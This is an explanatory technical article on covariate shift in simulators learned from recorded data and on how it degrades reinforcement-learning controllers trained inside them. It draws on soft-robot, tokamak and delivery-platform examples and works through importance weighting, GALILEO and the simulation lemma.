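# Covariate shift in simulators learned from recorded data, and its effect on controllers trained inside them

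## Training a controller in a simulator learned from recorded data

A controller (or policy) is a rule that picks an action for each state of a machine or process. Reinforcement learning improves this rule by trial and error against a numerical reward, and it usually needs far more trials than are practical on a real machine. Engineers can instead run all the trials inside a learned simulator, a model fitted to recordings of the machine that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. Many papers call this a dynamics model or a world model. But the trained controller tends to take the real machine into states that the recordings cover thinly, where the model's predictions are worst. Statisticians call this change in the model's inputs covariate shift.

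In *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics*, Kaundinya, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a soft robot arm in a simulator learned from recordings of that arm. The arm is 30 centimetres of silicone, hangs from its base, and bends as air pressure rises in its chambers. The team applied 400 randomly sampled pressure settings for 20 seconds each while cameras tracked the tip and midpoint, which produced 2.2 hours of recordings. They spent five minutes fitting a small system of polynomial equations with 6,924 parameters to this data, and did not change the equations afterwards. They then spent three hours training a controller to steer the simulated tip along moving targets. They warned that success in the model does not imply success on the hardware, and ran the controller on the real arm without further tuning.

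The team extrapolated that the same training on the real arm would have taken three years. Soft robots tolerate that much use poorly because their material deforms permanently and eventually fails. In other fields, training on the real system is dangerous or access to it is limited. Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, wanted to control the temperature and rotation of the plasma in DIII-D, a tokamak (a ring-shaped fusion machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields). Safety and cost rule out exploratory trials there, and experiment time is scarce. They had data from about 16,000 past shots (individual plasma pulses) and two new shots in which to test the controller. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list healthcare, education and driving among the fields with similar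 constraints. Offline reinforcement learning is the usual name for learning from a fixed record with no further interaction, whether or not the method uses a simulator.

Training inside a learned simulator predates these two cases. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) credit Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) with showing that agents can train entirely inside simulations generated by a neural network. They also note that the term "world model" has since come to include video generators and much else. In the narrower sense relevant to control, it means a learned transition function plus a reward predictor.

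### States, rewards and values

The state $s$ is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment, ideally including everything about the system that affects what happens next. For the arm, the cameras supply six numbers, three coordinates each for the tip and the midpoint. These positions don't include velocity, so Kaundinya and colleagues stack each reading with two earlier ones before fitting. The action $a$ is what the controller sets, here five air pressures. The transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $r(s,a)$ scores the step, for instance by how close the tip is to its target. A controller $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

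Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return of a run is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 at every step, the first three steps contribute $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$ to the return, and the total approaches $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$ as the run gets longer. A single reward of 10 after twenty steps adds about 1.2 to the return when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 8.2 when $\gamma = 0.99$, so the discount factor largely determines how much distant consequences matter in training. Reinforcement learning looks for the controller with the highest expected return, $J_T(\pi)$.

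A value function is the expected return from a given starting point onwards: $V^\pi(s)$ from a state, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ from a state and a first action. Since the return after one step is itself a return, values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ comes from the transition function and $a'$ from the controller.

The visitation distribution records how often each state-action pair occurs when a controller runs, with later steps discounted in the same way as rewards:

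$$d^\pi_T(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes $d^\pi_T$ sum to 1. Some definitions omit it, in which case the sum is $1/(1-\gamma)$. With the factor included, the expected return is the average reward under $d^\pi_T$ divided by $1-\gamma$. The same controller has a visitation distribution $d^\pi_T$ on the real system and a different one, $d^\pi_{\hat T}$, in a learned simulator $\hat T$, because the simulator's errors lead the controller to different states.

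### From the recording to the deployed controller

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) describes a procedure it calls Batch, which has four steps: sampling transitions from the real system, choosing the model that fits them best, solving for a good controller in that model, and running the controller on the real system. These steps have changed little since then.

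The recording is a set of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, and the human or machine that chose the actions is called the behaviour policy. This policy determines which states and actions appear in the data. Kaundinya and colleagues could design their behaviour policy and used a random sweep over the pressures. The tokamak shots come from more than a decade of experiments run for other purposes. At 50 samples a second and four to five seconds a shot, they amount to between three and four million transitions. *GroundedDream* (2026), which optimises controllers for a two-armed robot in a learned world model, uses data from running an early version of the controller 80 times per task. The legged-robot work *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) cautions that a single controller covers only a narrow region of states and actions, and uses data from a pool of controllers instead.

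Next comes the fit, almost always by maximum likelihood. Out of a class of candidate models, the engineer picks the one that gives the recorded next states the highest probability:

$$\hat T = \arg\max_{T'} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log T'(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i).$$

Ross and Bagnell point out that this is the same as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted distribution is from the true one. The divergence is the average of $\log T$ minus the average of $\log T'$, and only the second average depends on the candidate $T'$.

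The model often outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each number in the next state. The loss per prediction is, up to a constant, $\tfrac12\left[(s'-\mu)^2/\sigma^2 + \log \sigma^2\right]$. If a prediction misses by 2, the loss is 2.0 with $\sigma = 1$, about 1.2 with $\sigma = 2$ and about 2.3 with $\sigma = 10$, so it is higher when the spread is too small or too large for the error. If $\sigma$ is fixed, maximum likelihood reduces to least squares, the method used to fit the coefficients of the arm's polynomials. Sonker and colleagues trained the means by squared error first and the spreads by likelihood afterwards. Some projects also fit the reward, but this is unnecessary in tracking tasks because the reward follows from the predicted state and the target.

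The fitting formula sums over recorded transitions, so a region that supplies 1% of the data has 1% of the influence on the fit, however much time a future controller will spend there. Validating on held-out data doesn't help, because that data has the same gaps.

A single model gives little sign of where it lacks data, because its spread $\sigma$ describes noise in the transitions it has seen. Uncertainty that more data would reduce is called epistemic uncertainty. It is usually estimated with an ensemble, which is several models trained separately on the same data, often each on its own random resample. If five models put the arm's tip at 41, 42, 42, 42 and 43 millimetres, there is probably enough data to predict its position, but not if the predictions range from 20 to 60. Sonker and colleagues use 25 networks. *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Model-based Offline RL via Shifts-aware Reward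 Learning* (2024) uses a smaller, more typical ensemble. It trains seven models, keeps the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions, and picks among those at random while simulating. The models can agree and still be wrong, because networks of one design trained on one dataset can share a mistake. The tokamak team therefore built a second simulator of a different design, a transformer, purely for testing.

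A rollout starts from a recorded state. The controller picks an action, the simulator predicts the next state, and that prediction becomes the input for the next step. The arm's rollouts each last for a whole target track, and many run in parallel. For the tokamak, each rollout uses one network drawn from the 25, and the targets come from other real shots in the same experimental session, which keeps them physically attainable. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) builds on MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which runs rollouts for a set number of steps, stores the results, and updates the controller on a mixture of recorded and simulated transitions. When the real system is available, MBPO also collects new data and refits the model. Offline, no new data corrects the model's mistakes, and the controller may learn to exploit them.

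Most of these projects improve the controller with some form of actor-critic learning, which trains two functions side by side. The actor is the controller. The critic is an estimate of the value function, and it learns by bootstrapping, that is, by updating one value estimate with the help of another. Say the critic currently puts a state-action pair at 7. A simulated step from there earns a reward of 1 and leads to a pair that the critic puts at 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the Bellman equation suggests $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$, and the critic moves its estimate part of the way, perhaps to 7.12. The actor, for its part, becomes more likely to choose actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate for the state, and less likely to choose the others. No one has to wait for the end of a run to learn from it. The price is that the 8 was itself an estimate, and if it was wrong the error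 has now spread to the earlier pair. (The resampling used for ensembles also goes by the name of bootstrapping; the two have nothing to do with each other.)

Deployment is the simplest step. The controller runs without the simulator, which is a large part of the appeal. DIII-D's control system works in 20-millisecond cycles, and measurement takes 8 to 11 milliseconds of each cycle. Sonker and colleagues report that their controller computes an action in 0.29 milliseconds, whereas the best version of replanning with the simulator every cycle took 42 milliseconds.

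### Covariate shift and other kinds of mismatch

The simulator is fitted to recorded state-action pairs, which follow a distribution $d^D(s,a)$. Covariate shift means that the pairs the controller $\pi$ visits follow a different distribution, $d^\pi(s,a)$, while the true transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ stays the same. *Weighted model estimation for offline model-based reinforcement learning* (Hishinuma and Senda, 2021) describes the offline problem in these terms. Ross and Bagnell illustrate covariate shift with a helicopter. An expert flies close to a desired path, an engineer fits a model to the flight data, and the controller trained on that model drifts off the path into states the data doesn't cover. The helicopter still obeys the same physics. Whether the drift does any harm depends on how well the model predicts in those states.

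This differs in two ways from textbook covariate shift, in which, for example, a model trained on posts from one social media platform has to classify posts from another. First, the new distribution changes whenever the controller does. Second, there are two possible new distributions: $d^\pi_{\hat T}$, over the pairs on which the simulator makes its predictions during training, and $d^\pi_T$, over the pairs that the controller will encounter on the real machine. The engineer can easily get samples from the first but can't get any from the second.

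Covariate shift is different from a change in the system itself, which is usually called dynamics shift. *MOBODY* (2025) deals with a source system and a target system whose transition functions differ, so the same action in the same state leads to a different result. DIII-D has undergone something similar, with upgrades to its sensors, actuators and walls during the decade that its data span. Even a perfect simulator of the old machine, which covariate shift would not affect, would be wrong about the new one. The term "dynamics shift" is used loosely, and in *DARA* (2022) it also covers the gap that any finite sample leaves between estimated and true probabilities when transitions are random.

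Label shift can be confused with covariate shift. Under label shift, the frequency of each label changes, but the distribution of inputs for a given label stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of applying results from a medical study with equal numbers of healthy and infected people to the general population. The share of infected people changes, but infected people look the same in both groups. In a simulator, the label is the next state, and the inputs are the current state and action. A new controller changes how often each next state occurs, but it also changes which states and actions lead to it. If the recorded arm always approached a certain position slowly and the new controller swings into it, the distribution of states and actions leading to that position changes, so this is not label shift.

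In a tokamak, the measurements also differ between training and live operation. The simulator uses smooth plasma profiles that analysts reconstruct after each shot, but during a live shot the controller receives quick, noisy estimates. Sonker and colleagues trained a separate network to convert the smooth profiles into noisy estimates, so that the controller would train on realistic inputs.

In the older kind of simulator, an engineer writes the physics equations by hand. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the common practice in robotics of training in such a simulator and compensating for its differences from the hardware, for example by domain randomization, which varies the simulator's settings during training. The errors in these simulators come from wrong or missing physics and need not follow the pattern of any recorded data. A learned simulator, by contrast, can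 be excellent where the recordings are dense, even with no physics in it, and useless a short distance away. Often only one of the two kinds is practical. For example, according to Sonker and colleagues, no physics code reliably models how plasma profiles evolve, and the existing codes are slow and need retuning for each machine.

Hand-written simulators also stand in for real systems in benchmarks. D4RL is a collection of fixed datasets for offline reinforcement learning, many of them from simulated walking and running robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. NeoRL is a similar collection that tries to be closer to industrial practice, with smaller datasets recorded from cautious controllers. LIBERO is a suite of simulated household manipulation tasks for a robot arm, with instructions in everyday language and human demonstrations. In all three the system is simulated, so researchers can test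 a trained controller as often as they like without hardware problems such as lagging pressure valves or worn silicone.

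## When a change of inputs harms a learned simulator

The engineer has true next states only for state-action pairs drawn from $d^D$, the distribution in the recorded data. Running the controller $\pi$ gives two other distributions over state-action pairs, $d^\pi_{\hat T}$ in the simulator and $d^\pi_T$ in reality. The engineer can draw unlimited samples from the simulator, but their next states are the simulator's predictions, so they add no information about the real system.

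A controller can behave very differently in a learned simulator than in the real environment. Hishinuma and Senda recorded a pendulum under random torques, fitted a small neural network to the data by ordinary maximum likelihood, and used the network to evaluate a controller that swings the pendulum upright. The controller succeeds in the real environment, with an average return of −15.7. In the fitted simulator it never gets the pendulum upright and the estimated return is −80.7, so an engineer who looked only at simulated runs would reject a good controller.

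### When the shift does no lasting harm

A change of inputs need not cause errors like this. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides, gives a short argument. Fix one state and action, and compare the true transition function $T$ with any candidate $T'$ by their average log-likelihood there:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\left[\log T(s'\mid s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\left[\log T'(s'\mid s,a)\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,T') \ge 0.$$

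The true distribution of outcomes given an input has the highest expected log-likelihood at every input, so it also has the highest average, however often each input occurs. If the model class contains this distribution and the data are sufficient to identify it, maximum likelihood finds it from any mixture of inputs. The new controller can then visit those inputs in different proportions, and more data will remove any error that remains.

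With limited data the shift still has a cost. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that the excess loss on the new inputs shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\left(\mathcal{I}_{\text{new}}\,\mathcal{I}_{\text{rec}}^{-1}\right)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded examples and each $\mathcal{I}$ is a Fisher information matrix, a measure of how precisely data from that distribution determine the model's parameters. They also proved that no other method does better by more than a constant factor.

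Suppose the true function is $x^2$, the recorded outputs include some noise, the recorded inputs are uniform on 0 to 1, and the engineer fits a quadratic. The trace is 3 for new inputs from the same interval, one for each coefficient, and 255 for new inputs between 1 and 2, so the squared error is 85 times as large after the shift. With 1,000 recorded points and noise of 0.1, the typical error rises from about 0.005 to 0.05. With 100,000 points, the error after the shift is back to 0.005. The fit works on the new interval, even though it doesn't overlap the old one, because three coefficients determine the whole curve and data from any interval determine all three.

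### A model class that lacks the truth

Next, we fit a straight line to the same parabola, without noise. On 0 to 1 the best line is $x - 1/6$, and its mean squared error of 1/180 (a typical miss of 0.07) looks harmless. At $x = 2$ the line predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. Its mean squared error from 1 to 2 is 241 times its error on 0 to 1. More data from 0 to 1 would give the same line.

A line fitted on 1 to 2 is $3x - 13/6$. It predicts 3.83 at $x = 2$ and has a mean squared error of 1/180 on its own interval. A line can therefore fit either interval well but not both, and which line the fit returns depends on the distribution of the data. This is misspecification, which the quadratic avoids because it fits both intervals. Misspecification also explains the pendulum result. The network had two layers of eight units, too few to describe every motion in the record, so the ordinary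 fit matched the random motions better at the expense of accuracy in the swing-up.

The classical remedy is importance weighting. Each recorded example gets a weight equal to the density ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{rec}}(x)},$$

and the fit minimises the weighted sum of losses. The recorded density cancels, so the weighted average over the record estimates the average loss on the new inputs. Suppose the record covers 0 to 2 evenly and the new inputs all lie between 1 and 2. Unweighted, the best line is $2x - 2/3$, which predicts 3.33 at $x = 2$. The weights are 0 on the lower half and 2 on the upper half, and the weighted fit is the line that predicts 3.83. The price is accuracy elsewhere: at $x = 0$ this line gives −2.17 instead of 0.

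*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that with unlimited data, the density ratio is the best weight for a misspecified model and equal weights are best for a correct one. At moderate sample sizes, weights between these two work best, because large weights make the fit noisy. If only ten of 1,000 recorded points lie between 1 and 2, each gets a weight of about 100, and those ten points determine the line.

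If the record stops at 1, as in the original example, the method fails. Every recorded point has weight zero, and the ratio is undefined on the interval that matters. The weighted sum is then zero for every line, so it can't be used to choose among them. Weighting can only change how much each recorded example counts. Simulators present a further difficulty because the natural numerator is $d^\pi_T$, which nobody can sample offline. Hishinuma and Senda use simulated rollouts in its place.

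In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) show how much misspecification can harm least squares when nobody corrects for the shift. They assume that some model in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth at every input and that the density ratio never exceeds $C$. Even with unlimited data, the squared error of the ordinary fit on the new inputs can reach $C\varepsilon^2$, although the class contains a model whose squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ everywhere.

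The proof uses a class of two models. Suppose model A is off by 0.1 everywhere, while model B is exact on 96% of the recorded inputs and off by 0.5 on the other 4%. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01 on the recorded data, so least squares selects B if its error is even slightly lower. If a new controller then spends all its time in that 4%, the density ratio is 25 and B's mean squared error is 0.25, which is 25 times A's.

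Amortila and colleagues also found a fitting method that avoids the factor $C$ without any knowledge of the new inputs. It compares each pair of models only on the examples where their predictions differ by more than a threshold of about $3\varepsilon$. A and B differ by only 0.1 on the 96%, so the method ignores those examples, and B has the larger error on the rest. Searching over pairs of models is computationally much harder than least squares. Amortila and colleagues also apply the method to value functions, not to simulators.

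Using a bigger model may not solve this problem. Ge and colleagues argue that modern networks are so expressive that the model class nearly always contains something close to the truth, so ordinary maximum likelihood should be enough. But Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues had already pointed out in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (2008) that a model that is too complex has a huge variance, so in practice the class should be rich enough but no richer. Its size is usually chosen by cross-validation on held-out data, which is itself biased under covariate shift and needs the same weights.

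*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that earlier results on parametric models recommend weights only when the model is misspecified, and that researchers still disagree about the general case. Ge and colleagues themselves cite a result on kernel methods, a more flexible kind of model, in which the ordinary fit is provably not the best even though the model class contains the truth.

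### Inputs missing from the record

With a bigger model, the data must also rule out more functions. A network large enough to represent $x^2$ can also represent a function that equals $x^2$ up to 1 and then falls to zero by 2. Both functions fit a record on 0 to 1 perfectly. The theorem of Ge and colleagues does not cover this case because it requires $\mathcal{I}_{\text{rec}}$ to be invertible. Here it is not, since some parameter changes alter the predictions beyond 1 without altering any on the record. The theorem's main version also assumes a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have.

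So the quadratic predicted well at $x = 2$ mostly because the engineer chose to fit a quadratic. Where the physics justifies such a choice, it can substitute for data. A general-purpose network is not restricted to such a form, and its predictions far from the record depend on details of its architecture and training that are unrelated to the machine. Enlarging the class therefore reduces misspecification but increases the range of inputs that the record has to cover. For the large networks now common in learned simulators, poor coverage is probably the more serious problem.

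Coverage also depends on which actions were recorded in which states. A record can contain every state and every action of interest but still lack most of their combinations. This happens easily when one controller produced all the data.

### Data from a single controller

*Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a ball moving across a plane. The ball's height $y$ changes by the action $a$ plus noise, so the next height is $y + a$ on average. The behaviour policy keeps the ball near the line $y = 62.5$ by choosing actions close to $(62.5 - y)/15$. In the recorded data, $y$ is therefore nearly equal to $62.5 - 15a$, and the next height is nearly $62.5 - 14a$. A model that learned this last formula would fit the data well but wrongly predict that increasing $a$ lowers the next height.

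When the ball is at a height of 47.5, the behaviour policy picks an action of about 1, and both formulas predict 48.5. If a new controller picks 2, the ball goes to 49.5 on average, but the second formula predicts 34.5. The record contains heights near 47.5 and actions near 2, but never together. Chen and colleagues fitted a neural network to such data by ordinary supervised learning, and it learned the opposite of the true response.

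The behaviour policy also adds a little random variation to its actions, which in principle distinguishes the two formulas. A linear regression would need only a few hundred transitions to separate an effect of +1 from one of −14. The failure therefore comes from training flexible models on data with little useful variation, rather than from least squares itself.

Inverse propensity weighting is the standard correction in medical statistics, where doctors also choose treatments according to the patient's condition. It weights each example by one over the probability of the recorded action, as if all actions had been chosen uniformly at random. Chen and colleagues argue that this corrects the choice of action but not the states that a sequence of actions leads to. They also argue that a simulator has to work for many controllers that nobody knows in advance, whereas the weights suit only one.

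They propose to fit the simulator for the worst case:

$$\min_{\hat T}\ \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\beta_T,\ s'\sim T}\left[-\log \hat T(s'\mid s,a)\right].$$

Here $\beta$ is an adversarial controller that steers the real system to wherever the simulator predicts worst, and the simulator then has to improve there. On the recorded data, this is importance weighting with $d^\beta_T/d^D$, where $\beta$ changes as the simulator does. In the ball example, the team could generate data from every controller in a small family. After they repeatedly refitted the simulator on whichever dataset had the largest error, it had low error on all of them and responded correctly to actions.

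Those datasets aren't available offline, so the team's algorithm, GALILEO, approximates the adversary's distribution from the recorded data. Without a penalty, the adversary would put all its weight on the single worst state-action pair. A penalty on the squared density spreads the weight out. Maximising $\rho g - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\rho^2$ at each pair gives $\rho = g/\alpha$, where $\rho$ is the adversary's density, $g$ is the simulator's expected loss at that pair and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The density is therefore proportional to the loss, which is the divergence between the true and predicted next states plus the randomness of the true system.

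The divergence is unknown too, and GALILEO estimates it with two classifiers. It first trains an imitation of the behaviour policy and runs it in the current simulator. One classifier is trained to distinguish recorded triples of state, action and next state from simulated ones, and the other does the same for state-action pairs alone. The difference between their log outputs measures how realistic the predicted next state is, separately from how common the state and action are. GALILEO then updates the simulator in two ways. The first update rewards it for transitions that the classifiers score as realistic, and takes into account the later consequences of each prediction. The second fits it to the recorded data by maximum likelihood, with more weight on transitions that it reproduces poorly.

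The algorithm approximates the original objective through several shortcuts. The ideal adversarial distribution may be one that no controller can produce. The algorithm drops a normalising term, which Chen and colleagues admit adds bias in theory, and it uses the simulator's randomness in place of the true system's. When the first classifier's average output falls outside the range 0.4 to 0.6, the likelihood update reverts to unweighted fitting. The derivation motivates the weights but doesn't guarantee them, so the case for GALILEO depends on its experiments.

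One set of experiments uses a task based on the ball and varies how much random noise the behaviour policy adds to its actions. The errors below are measured over the whole range of possible actions, and models with the correct response have an error of about 5.

| Noise added to actions | Share of steps with noise | Ordinary fitting | Inverse propensity weighting | GALILEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
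| up to ±1 | 100% | 5.15 | 5.22 | 5.17 |
| up to ±0.2 | 100% | 4.73 | 5.50 | 4.73 |
| up to ±0.2 | 5% | 14.25 | 5.52 | 5.01 |
| up to ±0.05 | 100% | 23.64 | 5.02 | 4.70 |
| up to ±0.05 | 5% | 37.50 | 31.95 | 6.17 |

As the noise disappears, GALILEO gets only slightly worse, while ordinary fitting fails badly. The top two rows matter just as much in practice, because with noise of ±0.2 at every step, ordinary fitting does as well as GALILEO. An engineer who can still influence the recording may gain more by adding a little random variation to the actions than by using a better algorithm afterwards.

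The gains are smaller on simulated robots. Chen and colleagues trained simulators of three robots, each on D4RL data from one mediocre controller, and tested their predictions on data from other controllers. For the two-legged HalfCheetah, the error on an expert's data was 2.29 with GALILEO and 3.31 with ordinary fitting. Across the three robots and two test datasets, GALILEO's errors were 17% to 37% lower than those of ordinary fitting. They were still 2 to 11 times its error on the training data, so most of the harm from the shift remained. Controllers were then trained in the simulators for runs of 10 to 40 steps and scored on a scale where 100 is the score of a controller trained in the real environment. They averaged 51 with GALILEO and 21 with ordinary fitting. On HalfCheetah every method failed, and the robot stood still or walked backwards.

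The team also tested GALILEO on a large food-delivery platform, where human experts raise the allowances paid to couriers when too few of them are taking orders. High allowances therefore coincide with a low supply of couriers in the recorded data, just as large actions coincide with low positions of the ball. The ordinary model predicted that higher allowances reduce supply in almost all of the six cities studied, so a controller trained on it would cancel every allowance. GALILEO predicted that supply rises with the allowance in all six cities, and data from a randomised trial in one of them confirmed that GALILEO ranked the effects of allowances better than the ordinary model did.

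Chen and colleagues then used GALILEO's model to plan allowances and ran them for 14 days in one part of each city, while the experts kept setting allowances in the other part. The share of orders that a courier accepted within five minutes rose by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points relative to the experts' part. These gains over experienced people are modest, but they show that the model was good enough to act on. The trial didn't include a rival model, so it doesn't show how much the adversarial weights contributed.

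The theory behind GALILEO assumes that the behaviour policy gives every action some probability in every state. Chen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, since nobody can try arbitrary actions on a working system. Where the assumption fails, the density ratio is undefined, as it was for the line at $x = 2$, and reweighting the recorded data cannot show what the missing actions do.

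GALILEO still produces an answer in such cases because it adds some variation of its own. It sets a minimum spread for the imitated behaviour policy, so that the policy tries actions slightly different from the recorded ones, and it blurs the classifiers' inputs so that these actions don't stand out. A simulator that responds too strongly to the small deviations will produce unrealistic next states, and training will push it away from that response. This seems to amount to a preference for simulators in which slightly different actions have slightly different results. The preference favours the correct model in the ball example, where the true effect is +1 and the rival is −14. If the true effect were the large one, the same preference could select the wrong model, and the recorded data would not reveal the mistake.

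### What control engineers know about feedback data

Control engineers faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did, in system identification, which means fitting a model to recorded inputs and outputs. In open-loop identification, the engineer chooses the inputs without regard to the outputs, while in closed-loop identification, a controller computes each input from the measured outputs, as the ball's behaviour policy does. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) covers the two cases in separate chapters.

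The condition that the ball's record nearly violates is persistent excitation. Let $\phi_t$ be the vector of quantities from which a linear model predicts the next output. The data are persistently exciting if the matrix

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\phi_t\phi_t^\top$$

stays clearly invertible, which means that no fixed combination of these quantities is always close to zero. For the ball, $\phi_t = (y_t, a_t, 1)$, and the combination $y_t + 15a_t - 62.5$ is always close to zero. Adding any multiple of it to a correct model barely changes the fit, and subtracting it once turns $y + a$ into $62.5 - 14a$. For a linear model with constant noise, this matrix is also the Fisher information up to a scale factor, so persistent excitation is the condition that the theorem of Ge and colleagues needs.

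Engineers therefore design their test signals. In *Teaching data-driven control*, Witrant, Landau and Vaillant (2023) fit models of electric throttle valves from cars by switching the input voltage between two levels in a pseudorandom pattern of 511 steps. The pattern contains both fast and slow changes, and its longest step is long enough for the valve to settle.

Data recorded under feedback can still be used to fit a model. A survey by Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström found that some common methods fail on such closed-loop data, but that direct prediction-error fitting, a family of methods that includes maximum likelihood, gives correct estimates in a number of feedback cases. Feedback does not necessarily make the estimates less accurate, and the most informative inputs may even require it.

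Correlation between the input and the noise is a separate danger. Suppose a disturbance that lasts several steps raises the output, the controller lowers the input in response, and the disturbance raises the output again. A model that ignores the disturbance will attribute the higher output to the lower input. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, analyse this bias and show that a suitable model of the noise avoids it. Neither more data nor weights based on the recorded states and actions will correct it.

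The delivery platform could have the same problem. If the experts raised allowances because of roadworks that the record doesn't mention, the estimated effect of allowances would be wrong even if allowances varied widely. Chen and colleagues assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant. The definition of covariate shift also requires this, because if something relevant is missing, the relation between recorded inputs and outputs changes with the controller.

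Even without such disturbances, a model that predicts well in open loop can predict poorly in closed loop. For example, the real system might be $y_{t+1} = 0.9y_t + u_{t-1}$, where the input $u$ acts after a delay of one step, while the model omits the delay and uses $y_{t+1} = 0.9y_t + u_t$. If the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays there, both outputs climb toward 10 and never differ by more than 1. With the controller $u_t = -1.2y_t$, however, each output in the model is −0.3 times the last, so any deviation dies out within a few steps. In the real system, the same controller makes the output oscillate, with swings that grow by about 10% per step.

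The delay is hard to see in a record of slowly changing inputs, because $u_t$ and $u_{t-1}$ are nearly always equal. The new controller changes the input at every step, and the difference between $u_t$ and $u_{t-1}$ then determines whether the system is stable. This is covariate shift in a misspecified model. A test signal with fast changes would have revealed the missing delay before anyone designed the controller.

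An inaccurate model can also produce a good controller. The throttle valves that Witrant and colleagues studied have strong hysteresis: the angle at a given voltage depends on whether the valve was opening or closing, and the pattern varies between valves and even over time in a single valve. The researchers ignored the hysteresis and fitted each valve with a linear model of two parameters. Simple feedback controllers designed from these models, one for each valve, made all eight valves follow the intended movements closely over a wide range of angles. The models left out the hysteresis, but each controller measured the angle every 50 milliseconds and corrected the resulting errors.

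## How prediction errors become lost performance

As the throttle valves and the missing delay showed, the size of a prediction error is a poor guide to how much performance the controller loses. The simulation lemma uses the simulator's error on each single step to bound the difference between a controller's return in the simulator and its return in reality.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved the lemma for an algorithm that explores an unknown system and must determine when its estimated transition probabilities are accurate enough to plan with. Their proof compares the probabilities of whole paths in the two systems, after setting aside paths that include a very unlikely transition. Under this proof, halving the error in the return requires transition probabilities that are four times as accurate. Lecture notes such as *Approximate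 Planning* use a different proof, in which the error in the return is proportional to the error in the probabilities.

### The simulation lemma step by step

Take one controller $\pi$ and run it in the real system $T$ and in the simulator $\hat T$. Assume that the reward function is known and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $V$ be the controller's value function in reality and $\hat V$ its value function in the simulator. Each satisfies its own Bellman equation, and when we subtract one from the other the immediate rewards cancel:

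$$\hat V(s) - V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}\hat V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}V(s')\right].$$

The two terms on the right differ in both the transition function and the value function. To separate these differences, add and subtract $\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}V(s')$, the real value of the state that the simulator predicts:

$$\hat V(s) - V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\Delta(s,a)\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,s'\sim\hat T}\left[\hat V(s') - V(s')\right],$$

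$$\text{where}\quad \Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}V(s').$$

Here $\Delta$ is the simulator's error on a single step, expressed in units of return. If the simulator moves a probability of 0.005 from a state worth 0 to a state worth 10, then $\Delta = 0.05$. The other term is the difference we started with, one step later, at a state that the simulator produced. We can expand it in the same way, which gives the $\Delta$ of the second step with a factor $\gamma^2$, then the $\Delta$ of the third step with $\gamma^3$, and so on. The remainder shrinks to zero, and what is left is a sum over all steps:

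$$J_{\hat T}(\pi) - J_T(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi_{\hat T}}\left[\Delta(s,a)\right].$$

Everything so far is exact. In a University of Washington lecture, Jamieson writes the same identity in matrix form, using a single matrix inverse to sum over steps. The average is over the state-action pairs that the controller visits in the simulator, and the recorded data don't appear in it. Swapping $T$ and $\hat T$ gives a second formula, which averages over the pairs that the controller visits in reality and uses simulated values in place of real ones.

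The bound follows from the largest possible $\Delta$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest L1 distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state, that is, the sum of the absolute differences in probability. This sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it turns up, so the simulator misplaces at most $\varepsilon/2$. Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\Delta$ is at most $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$, and

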